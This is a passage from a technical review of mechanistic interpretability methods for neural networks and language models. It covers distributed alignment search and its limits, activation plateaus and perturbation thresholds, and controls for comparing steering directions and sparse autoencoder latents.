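Gradient descent trains R while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures the IIA on new pairs. With k = 1, the first row of R is a direction d, and the swap reduces to $h' = h_b + d\,(d\cdot(h_s-h_b))$. This is an ordinary perturbation along d, except that the source determines its size. The experimenter has to pick k by hand, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns it.

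Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are the same if and only if the last two are. The obvious causal model computes the two equalities and compares them. In the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS aligned both equalities with an IIA of 1.00, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. A rival causal model stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step. It solves the task equally well, but its IIA was about 0.5, which is chance. So interventions can separate explanations that no ordinary input would separate. (These scores are for training pairs, from the best of three runs.)

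A subspace with a perfect score may still store something other than the variable being tested. In a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between two words, such as "taxi" implying "car". Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and split it almost perfectly (0.98) into one part for each word's identity. The subspace stored the identities of the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

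### Why the map has to be restricted

A rotation can only find variables that the network stores in linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, since any invertible function of the hidden state could replace R. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every invertible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

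- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. These two assumptions make the theorem plausible. Since no two inputs produce the same state, a complicated enough map can recover the entire input from the state and compute any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network doesn't compute it. Since the network can produce every output, the inverse map can send each swapped combination to a state that gives the required answer.

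The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained some. They used invertible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. This result goes beyond the theorem because these models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model learned the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A rotation's score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

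An IIA score is therefore informative only relative to the class of maps the experimenter allowed. This makes it awkward evidence for linear representation, because restricting the search to rotations assumes the variable is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues feel that the close match between the rotation's score and the model's performance on the task favours the linear hypothesis, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the rotation may have learned part of the task.

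However, their flexible maps had low IIA on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds its reply on this kind of failure. It accepts that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. For instance, if a network has a variable for whether a price lies between two bounds, that variable should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. On this view, linear maps are attractive because later layers can easily read linear information, but the right class of maps may differ between systems.

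Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot influence anything. Suppose we choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number, and replace the component along it for "the man" with the component for "the woman". The two components differ because of the gender neuron, but swapping them also changes the activation along the verb-number direction, which makes the verb plural. The swap therefore makes it look as if the model computes verb number from gender.

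They prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and the spread within each group is small enough compared with the shift needed to change the output. Their proof for rotations requires stricter conditions. Their experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this made gender appear to control verb number, which rotations alone could not do consistently. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition, which a published benchmark treats as a plausible part of the model's algorithm. But removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore doesn't seem to need this apparent variable, unless backup components compensated for its removal.

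### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Another problem appears even with a single direction and a plain rotation. A direction trained with DAS often changes the output more than replacing the *whole* state at the same place. On CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the full replacement. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this excess comes mostly from the training objective, rather than from isolating the concept from interference by the rest of the state.

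Let g be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of g with respect to the hidden state, taken halfway between the two states. Whole-state patching adds Δ to the base state and changes g by about w·Δ. Swapping only the component along d adds d(d·Δ), so to first order its effect is

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the later layers respond to a unit step along d, and the second is how far apart the two states are along d. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole space, then

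$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta,$$

because the left side is the dot product of w and Δ written out in the coordinates of that basis. The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

Take w = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1). The whole state has an effect of 2 − 1 = 1.

| Direction d | Response per unit step, w·d | Difference between states, d·Δ | Effect |
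|---|---|---|---|
| First axis, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Along Δ, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Along w, (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Halfway between Δ and w, (0.99, 0.16) | 1.81 | 1.15 | 2.08 |

Patching the first axis has twice the effect of patching everything because it leaves out the second axis, which contributes −1. The calculation doesn't involve any concept, so the larger effect isn't evidence that the first axis represents one more cleanly. Patching along Δ or along w has the same effect as patching everything, w·Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between them has the largest effect, ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), which is greater than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

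The same formula applies to the gender neuron. If the inputs differ only along the first axis, Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second, w = (0, 1), then patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching along the direction halfway between the two axes has an effect of 0.5. This has the same form as the "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Wu and colleagues dispute their interpretation.

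The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, pushes training towards such mixtures because it keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises towards 1, even after the effect exceeds that of replacing the whole state. Squared error against a target avoids this because it penalises overshooting the target as well as falling short.

### The effect of changing the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the readout, their term for the residual stream after the last layer at the final position. The logits depend only on this vector, so replacing it reproduces the source's output exactly. The resulting change in g is the total effect, which corresponds to a normalised patching score of 1.

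Single DAS directions trained with cross-entropy had effects larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the network, inputs, location and starting directions the same, but trained with a squared-error loss that targeted the total effect. The resulting effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%.

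They also checked whether the excess could come from a second difference between the inputs that partly cancels the first. For example, CausalGym's agreement tasks replace "minister" with "senators", which changes both the noun and its number. When they changed only the number, the excess remained in all 84 combinations. Testing on new pairs of the same kind didn't remove it either, since a shift that every pair shares carries over to new pairs. The main exception was indirect object identification with twenty different names, where no single direction worked well enough across all the pairs to reach the total effect, though subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it.

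At the readout, the first-order theory also predicts the size of the excess before any training. In tasks with only two possible answers, w points in almost the same direction for every pair, and the largest effect of any single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole, where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of 3.3. In thirteen models, the prediction typically differed from the measured maximum by 2 to 6%. The typical error was 28% in the other model, Gemma-2-9B, which passes its logits through a function that flattens large values.

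In the middle of a network, replacing the state at one position usually has less than the total effect, because other positions still carry the base input. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of whole-state patching separately at 18,221 places in six small models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. When trained with squared error to match the whole-state effect at each place, DAS stayed close to that effect, but it overshot when trained to match the total effect. So a learned direction tends to have whatever effect it is trained to produce, as long as some direction can produce it.

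Much of the excess in the middle layers comes from changes in attention. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and completes the verdict with "great" or "terrible". Replacing the whole state at the verb ("cherished" or "hated") in layer 10 produced 0.09 times the total effect, but patching only the DAS direction there produced 0.86 times. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect also fell to 0.09. Patching the DAS direction had made later positions attend more to the verb, unlike replacing the whole state. Over all 18,221 places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the whole-state effect.

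The first-order theory predicts less well here. Its predicted excess ranked places only moderately well (mean rank correlation 0.62), and at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places. A single gradient can't capture attention weights that stay small until a score has changed a lot and then rise quickly.

### Re-reading the benchmarks

CausalGym ranks methods by how far their directions move the output, and DAS comes first. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, linear probes and differences of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS stayed above every other method. But when they rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models, DAS's entire lead came from exceeding whole-state patching at the places where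 DAS did best, and not from finding better places.

Some published conclusions still hold after the comparison. The route that CausalGym infers for words such as "any", which need an earlier "no", passes through the places where patching the whole state also has the largest effect. Other researchers reported that a sentiment direction produced 109.8% of the total effect. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the direction's effect may not exceed the total.

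The excess may not show up in accuracy scores such as IIA. Suppose g starts at −2, whole-state patching raises it by 3, and a learned direction raises it by 8. Both interventions flip the answer, so each counts as one success. DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 readout cases, but its accuracy was significantly higher than whole-state patching's in only 555 of them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever somebody reports the effect of a learned direction:

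1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer, whichever shows the larger contribution from that place. Give an interval for the result.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

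They also advise repeating each measurement with attention held fixed. Together this takes at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients. For the film review, the results look like this, in multiples of the total effect:

| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Adjective, layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
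| Verb, layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| The word "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The verb in layer 10 has a larger learned effect than the adjective, but the adjective is more important according to the reference. A ratio below 1, as for the adjective in layer 2, doesn't count against a method, because the reference may include an effect that appears only when another region changes too.

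### What a successful direction establishes

If a learned direction has a high IIA on new pairs of inputs, the hidden states of the two inputs differ along it, and the later layers respond to a step of that size. Someone can therefore use the direction to control the output. But as with steering, a high IIA doesn't show that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, because the two factors in e(d) can come from different components of d, as they do with the gender neuron.

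Comparing the direction with whole-state patching exposes that case if the causal model predicts the source's own answer, but this condition fails for the carry variable. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81, but copying the whole state at the last position would push the model towards 29. Claims about one variable among several therefore need other support, such as removing the direction or testing new kinds of input.

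Matching the whole-state effect doesn't identify the direction either. In the example with w = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), the directions along Δ and w both have an effect of 1 but are 72 degrees apart. Their thresholds also differ greatly, since to first order, raising g by 1 takes a step of 1.41 along Δ but only 0.45 along w. DAS and whole-state patching don't reveal this difference because both take the step size from the source.

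## Measuring how far a state can move before the output changes

Researchers measure thresholds directly by running a sweep:

1. Run the network on an ordinary input and save the hidden state at one layer and position.
2. Choose a direction to move it in, or another input's state to move it towards.
3. Create a series of altered states, each a little further along this path.
4. Insert each one, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the output or a late hidden state has moved from its original value.
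5. Plot this response against the distance moved, and find where it first crosses a chosen cut-off. That distance is the threshold.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran such sweeps on GPT-2 small with ten-token pieces of web text. They perturbed the last token's state at the start of the second layer. One of their cut-offs was a KL divergence of 0.5 between the original and new outputs.

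### Choices that affect the threshold

A straight step h + td changes both the direction and the length of the state. Layer normalisation removes most of the difference in length before each block, so the block's input depends mainly on the angle. If d is perpendicular to a state of length 1, a step of 1 turns the state by 45 degrees, a step of 2 by 63 and a step of 10 by 84, and no step turns it by 90. The far end of a long sweep therefore tests nearly the same normalised state again and again. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, ran into this problem and switched to rotating the state at constant length, as several other studies do:

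$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h + \sin\alpha\;\|h\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}.$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of d perpendicular to h. A rotation by α moves the state a distance of 2‖h‖ sin(α/2), so a 40-degree rotation moves it 0.68 times its length.

Length also matters when the target is another natural state. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular states of equal length, the vector has only 71% of that length. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses straight lines and argues that the vector keeps roughly normal length along most of them, but this is true only if the two states point in similar directions. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) avoids the problem by rotating the direction and interpolating the length separately. Heimersheim and Mendel tried both straight steps and rotations.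 The curves differed, but with both methods the output changed little near natural states.

Most studies perturb an early layer and measure the response at a late one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer, because the flat region is clearer when more layers lie in between. When Janiak and colleagues moved the perturbation in Qwen2-1.5B from the first layer to the seventh, the response became smoother but still jumped near the middle of the path. A threshold therefore applies only to the pair of layers used to measure it.

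KL divergence can make a response curve start flat even in a linear network, because it is zero at the original state and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero. If two tokens start out equally likely and each unit step raises their logit difference by 1, the divergence is 0.03 after a step of 0.5, 0.12 after a step of 1 and 0.43 after a step of 2. For small steps, doubling the step roughly quadruples the divergence. The Euclidean distance between hidden states, by contrast, grows in proportion to the step in a linear network. A flat start in a KL curve is therefore evidence about the network only when the curve is compared with a distance curve or with the same sweep from a different starting point.

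Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that using one cut-off for all directions, which would make their thresholds comparable, didn't work in practice. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Some never reached the cut-off, and others crossed it almost at once. So they set a separate cut-off for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. This guarantees that both directions have a threshold, but we can compare thresholds only within a pair. Each of their curves is also a median over 30 inputs, which hides how much the threshold depends on the state.

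### Plateaus and boundaries

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated natural states in GPT-2 small towards random directions and found that the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees. It rose immediately when they started instead from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural states. KL divergence always starts with a slope of zero, but this can't explain the difference because both tests used KL divergence. Heimersheim and Mendel called the flat region an activation plateau, but warned that the explanation might be trivial, for instance that GPT-2 behaves strangely on states it never normally produces.

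Janiak and colleagues then moved the last token's state from one natural state to another in 50 steps. The first state came from the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second from the same prompt with "in" as the last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and hardly changed again. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump was a change in prediction and not only in an internal distance.

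Not every pair produces a plateau. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the response was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts lie in the same stable region and different ones in separate regions, but the evidence that the regions divide by meaning is weak. In their hand-picked prompts, they classed a pair that differs only in "her" and "him" as dissimilar and a pair that differs in "of" and "in" as similar. In a larger sample, pairs with a nearly constant slope consistently shared their last token, and pairs with very steep jumps did not. Because Janiak and colleagues perturbed the last token's state after just one layer, the regions may partly reflect which token it is.

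Training produces these boundaries. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, models with random weights responded almost linearly, and the jump became steeper with training. Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it was also steeper in the larger ones. In flat slices through OLMo-7B's hidden states, a smooth gradient turned into distinct regions with sharp edges, and some regions appeared to split as training continued.

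Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of paths that crossed one boundary, and typically found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP had changed sign. This is an underestimate, because it leaves out every other layer and any gate that switched and switched back. A boundary is not the switching point of a single neuron, unlike in the example of the ReLU gate with a cut-off of 2. In a ReLU network, the output is exactly linear as long as no gate switches. A plateau evidently contains many of these linear pieces, so the point where the nearest gate switches is a poor guide to where the output will change.

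Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they used rotations instead of straight lines, so Gemma may not be an exception.

Finlayson and colleagues extended the result to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle of constant-length states through two natural states, passed these states through a few middle layers, and measured how quickly the output changed around the circle. It changed slowly near each natural state and quickly in between, which means the layers pull the states near each natural state together and push the two groups apart. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance as natural ones usually shared a single slow region. The height of the barrier between two states distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an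 AUROC of at least 0.938 in all three models.

The measured width of a plateau depends on what the experimenter counts as a change, so a push within the plateau can still change some behaviours. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports that the largest steering push that kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on multiplication problems within 5 percentage points was 1% of the residual stream's length. The plateau in GPT-2 small extended to 68% of the state's length. The two figures come from different models, directions and interventions, but multiplication is also a stricter test, since one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

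### How the MLPs sharpen a boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the parts of the network that produce plateaus. They interpolated between prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in" in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. If A and B are the outputs at the two ends of the path and x is the output at some point along it, the relative distance is

$$r = \frac{\|x-A\|}{\|x-A\|+\|x-B\|}.$$

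If the output moved from A to B in a straight line at constant speed, r would rise steadily from 0 to 1. With a plateau, r stays near 0, rises steeply, and then stays near 1.

When they measured r after each layer in turn, every layer made the flat parts flatter and the rise steeper. Starting the interpolation earlier had the same effect. To separate the effect of the number of layers from that of their position, they moved a fixed-width window of layers through the network. Boundaries formed at every position, so no particular layer contains the boundary, though early layers sharpened them more than late ones.

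To test whether attention causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type of block at a time by fixing its output to the average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Attention was a plausible cause because, as Shinkle points out in a comment, once one attention score is far below the others, the softmax reduces its weight to nearly zero, and lowering the score further changes almost nothing. Attention may matter more for a perturbation in the middle of a sentence, as it did in Tanyel and Ayvaz's film review, because Shinkle and Heimersheim perturbed only the last token, which no later token could attend to.

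Layer normalisation isn't necessary either. The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without it, although that model began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and may have kept structure it learned with normalisation.

Next they computed the Jacobian of each MLP at every step along the path. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) peaked at the boundary, broadly in early layers and more narrowly in later ones. More neurons also changed sign per unit of distance there. This increase didn't appear for a pair without a plateau.

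Many layers with mild effects can together produce a sharp boundary because their slopes multiply. Suppose each layer changes a state's relative position u between the two ends to 3u² − 2u³. This curve is flat at both ends and has a slope of only 1.5 in the middle.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
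| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.263 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.737 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.995 |

After four layers, the slope in the middle is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and a state that started 30% of the way across is almost back at its own end. This is also partly why the peaks narrow, since by the later layers most states have moved away from the boundary and few steps of the sweep still land near it. Shinkle and Heimersheim illustrate their mechanism mostly with single pairs of prompts, so it isn't clear how much the MLPs' role varies between pairs.

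### What later layers undo

If layers pull states back, a perturbation should shrink as it passes through the network. Guda (2026) observed this in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. For each model, Guda set aside the unembedding vector of the predicted token and found the remaining directions, at most twelve, along which states varied most across prompts. Guda then rotated the part of the state in those directions by about 102 degrees on average, about an eighth of the way through the network. By the second-to-last layer, that part had returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven dense models. It recovered less completely in most of the mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. In GPT-OSS 120B, it was still about 30 degrees off on a varied set of prompts.

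This recovery can happen without any layer responding to the perturbation. Natural states usually grow longer from layer to layer, so later contributions can outweigh an early change. If a component of length 1 is rotated 100 degrees, and later layers add 20 units along its original direction, as they would have without the rotation, the sum is only about 3 degrees off.

The network also needs enough remaining layers to recover. When Guda rotated the same kind of component about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation, the first generated token changed for 64% of prompts. Repeating the rotation can't explain a change in the first token, so the later layer probably matters more, although the prompts were also more open-ended.

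In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a layer reacts to its input. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern emerged during pretraining. When they multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2, the next layer's opposition to it increased nearly linearly with the factor. The MLPs seem to carry out most of the correction.

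A layer corrects only some perturbations. To first order, a perturbation Δ leaves a layer as Δ + JΔ, where J is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. When JΔ = λΔ, the layer erases the perturbation if λ = −1 and enlarges it by half if λ = 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues measured λ, using a symmetrised Jacobian, for the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer removed some components and amplified others.

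This mechanism is not enough to explain plateaus. A layer that always cancels half of a perturbation makes the network half as sensitive everywhere but doesn't create a flat region with a sharp edge. An edge could arise where the correction fails, and the correction did begin to weaken once the previous layer's contribution was more than doubled. But GPT-2 and Phi models don't show the pattern, and researchers first found plateaus in GPT-2.

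### Why plateaus defeat proportional predictions

At the last hidden state, the slope is enough to calculate the threshold. On a plateau, the slope is small and is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. In the four-layer illustration, a step of 0.3 moves the output by 0.005. If the response were proportional, moving the output by 0.5 would take a step of about 33, but a step of 0.5 is enough. Using the slope at the boundary underestimates the step needed, because the response levels off again on the other side.

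A concept's direction can therefore be correct and still give a poor estimate of how far the state must move to change the output. Ranking directions by their slopes at the natural state may also fail, because a direction with a slightly smaller slope could reach a boundary much sooner. The distance is easier to estimate for pairs of prompts without a plateau, and the lack of a plateau may explain why Ahmad and colleagues found almost linear responses between closely matched statements. A short sweep can show whether a pair has a plateau, but it requires running the perturbed network.

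Finlayson and colleagues show that locating the next flat region can help in choosing how far to push a state. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the two languages' mean states at layer 16. For each token, their adaptive method found the point in the neighbouring region where the output moved most slowly, and pushed the state there. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's top-ranked token was non-Chinese 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed push and 3.9% when the best push for each token was chosen with hindsight. On Wikipedia text, the gain over a fixed push was smaller (10.6% against 11.2%). The method takes less computation, but it still has to run several layers on many altered states to find the region, so it measures how far to push and doesn't predict it from the direction alone.

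### Rival explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation is *error correction*, in which the network filters out interference between overlapping features, for instance by ignoring any signal below a cut-off. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and pushes hardly any of them past the cut-off. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random step of length 2 typically has a component of about 0.07 along any given feature. With a cut-off of 0.2, fewer than one feature in a hundred would respond, whereas a step along a single feature would cross the cut-off at a length of 0.2. On this account, the network should be more sensitive to feature directions than to random directions or mixtures of features, a prediction researchers have tested separately.

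Error correction also suggests that a state built from the right features should have a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial states built from directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few active directions, called latents. These artificial states did not have plateaus like those of natural states. Either the latents are not the features that the network corrects, or a plateau also depends on which features occur together and how strongly. The result weakens the simplest version of error correction but does not rule it out.

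Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could instead reflect *learned robustness*, meaning that training may make the output insensitive to perturbations around the states that ordinary text produces, whether or not the network has linear features. This explanation fits the absence of plateaus in untrained models and the separate slow regions around natural states. But it gives no reason to expect the network to be especially sensitive to a concept's direction.

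The third possibility is a *return to a manifold*. Natural states may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may move a slightly displaced state back to it. Finlayson and colleagues found that most layers lengthen natural states a little, but many shorten artificial ones. After a few more layers, the artificial states start to grow at nearly the natural rate, which suggests that they have moved closer to natural states. However, two states can grow at the same rate while being far apart. A more specific prediction of the manifold account is that moving along the surface should change the output gradually, even if moving in a straight line between the same two states produces a jump.

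## Comparing candidate directions with fair controls

If error correction causes the plateaus, a step along a real feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long step along a meaningless direction. Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so researchers compare candidate directions with controls, and the choice of control has changed the conclusion more than once.

### Where candidate directions come from

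A contrastive direction starts from a concept that the experimenter chooses. The experimenter writes P pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", saves the last token's hidden state for each prompt, and averages the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(h(s_i^+) - h(s_i^-)\big).$$

Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel, leaving the shared difference. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector. Steering with such a vector is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

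Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled pairs. In the version that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe, an encoder turns the state x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f(x) + b_d,$$
$$\text{loss} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|w_i\|.$$

Here $w_i$ is column i of $W_d$ and serves as the direction of latent i. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents, so the trained autoencoder uses only a few latents for each state. L0 is the average number of active latents per state. In an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, trained on a four-layer transformer, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 but raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.25.

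This loss doesn't depend on what the network later does with the state. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore worry that an SAE may find a latent because a concept is frequent in the data rather than because the network uses it.

Andrew Mack and Alex Turner's MELBO (2024, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") selects directions purely by their later effect. It uses gradient ascent to find a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the states Z at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

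$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\ \sum_t \|Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0)\|^2,$$

where the sum runs over token positions and prompts. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note, many of these vectors produce interpretable steering at a large enough size, although nobody told the method which behaviours to look for. The fixed length seems to matter. On one prompt in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, Mack also tried the directions in which the objective curves most at the unperturbed state, and these did nothing interesting at any length, as one would expect on a plateau.

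### What a control has to match

A control needs the same step size as the candidate and should leave the altered state with the same norm. Rotating the state at constant length meets both requirements. Natural states also vary much more along some directions than others, and rotation doesn't control for this.

Suppose GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional states varied only within a 50-dimensional subspace, and the later layers responded only to that subspace. An isotropic direction, drawn so that all directions are equally likely, would have on average 50/768 of its squared length in the subspace, or about a quarter of its length. The difference between any two natural states would lie entirely in the subspace, so a step along it would need to be only about a quarter as long as an isotropic step to have the same effect, whether or not the difference represented a concept.

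Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 small is much less sensitive to isotropic directions. They therefore drew random states from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural states. The output changed sooner when they moved a natural state towards another natural state than when they moved it towards one of these random states.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from the original state x towards a target y is y − x, which contains −x. A step along it weakens the features already active in x as well as adding those of y, whereas an SAE latent has no such built-in component. If x and y are perpendicular and equally long, each unit step towards y takes 0.71 off the component along x. Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of control:

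| Control | Construction | Contains −x |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | a random vector, all directions equally likely | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | a random state with natural mean and covariance, minus x | yes |
| Natural difference | another natural state, minus x | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | one covariance-matched random state minus another | no |
| Natural mixture | one natural state minus another, neither of them x | no |

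They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens and averaged the KL divergence. Both differences changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did. The covariance-matched mixture had a larger effect than the isotropic direction, but the two mixtures had nearly equal effects, so the apparent advantage of natural states mostly disappeared.

Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying he is less confident in its result. But the subtraction may not explain all of the result, because the ordering was the same in the original experiment when the perturbations were rotations. Rotation uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to x, which removes the −x term.

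If the linear representation hypothesis is true, a natural mixture is also made of meaningful features. It is the difference between two weighted sums of features, so it combines perhaps a couple of hundred of them, about half with negative weights. If a candidate beats this control, a step concentrated on one direction does more than a step spread over many features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 differences between randomly paired natural states to get a random-difference direction. They consider it their most stringent control because it differs from a contrastive direction only in that the pairs share no concept.

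### How the baseline changed the verdict on SAEs

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic ran an early test of whether SAE latents matter to a network. Lindsey set active latents in a four-layer transformer to zero, or doubled them, and measured how much the model's loss rose. The loss rose more than it did under random perturbations, which suggested that changing latents is an effective way to change the output. But Lindsey warned that isotropic noise is a weak baseline, because an SAE learns to reconstruct natural states, so its latents probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter to the network, whatever concepts they represent. Lindsey also tried stronger baselines and considered the results supportive but preliminary.

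Wes Gurnee then reported a finding that seemed to count against SAEs. Although SAEs are trained to make their errors small, the errors they do make appeared to be unusually harmful. Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. In every layer, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities more. For the residual stream, they produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Differences in norm didn't explain the gap, and it persisted when Gurnee replaced the state of only one token.

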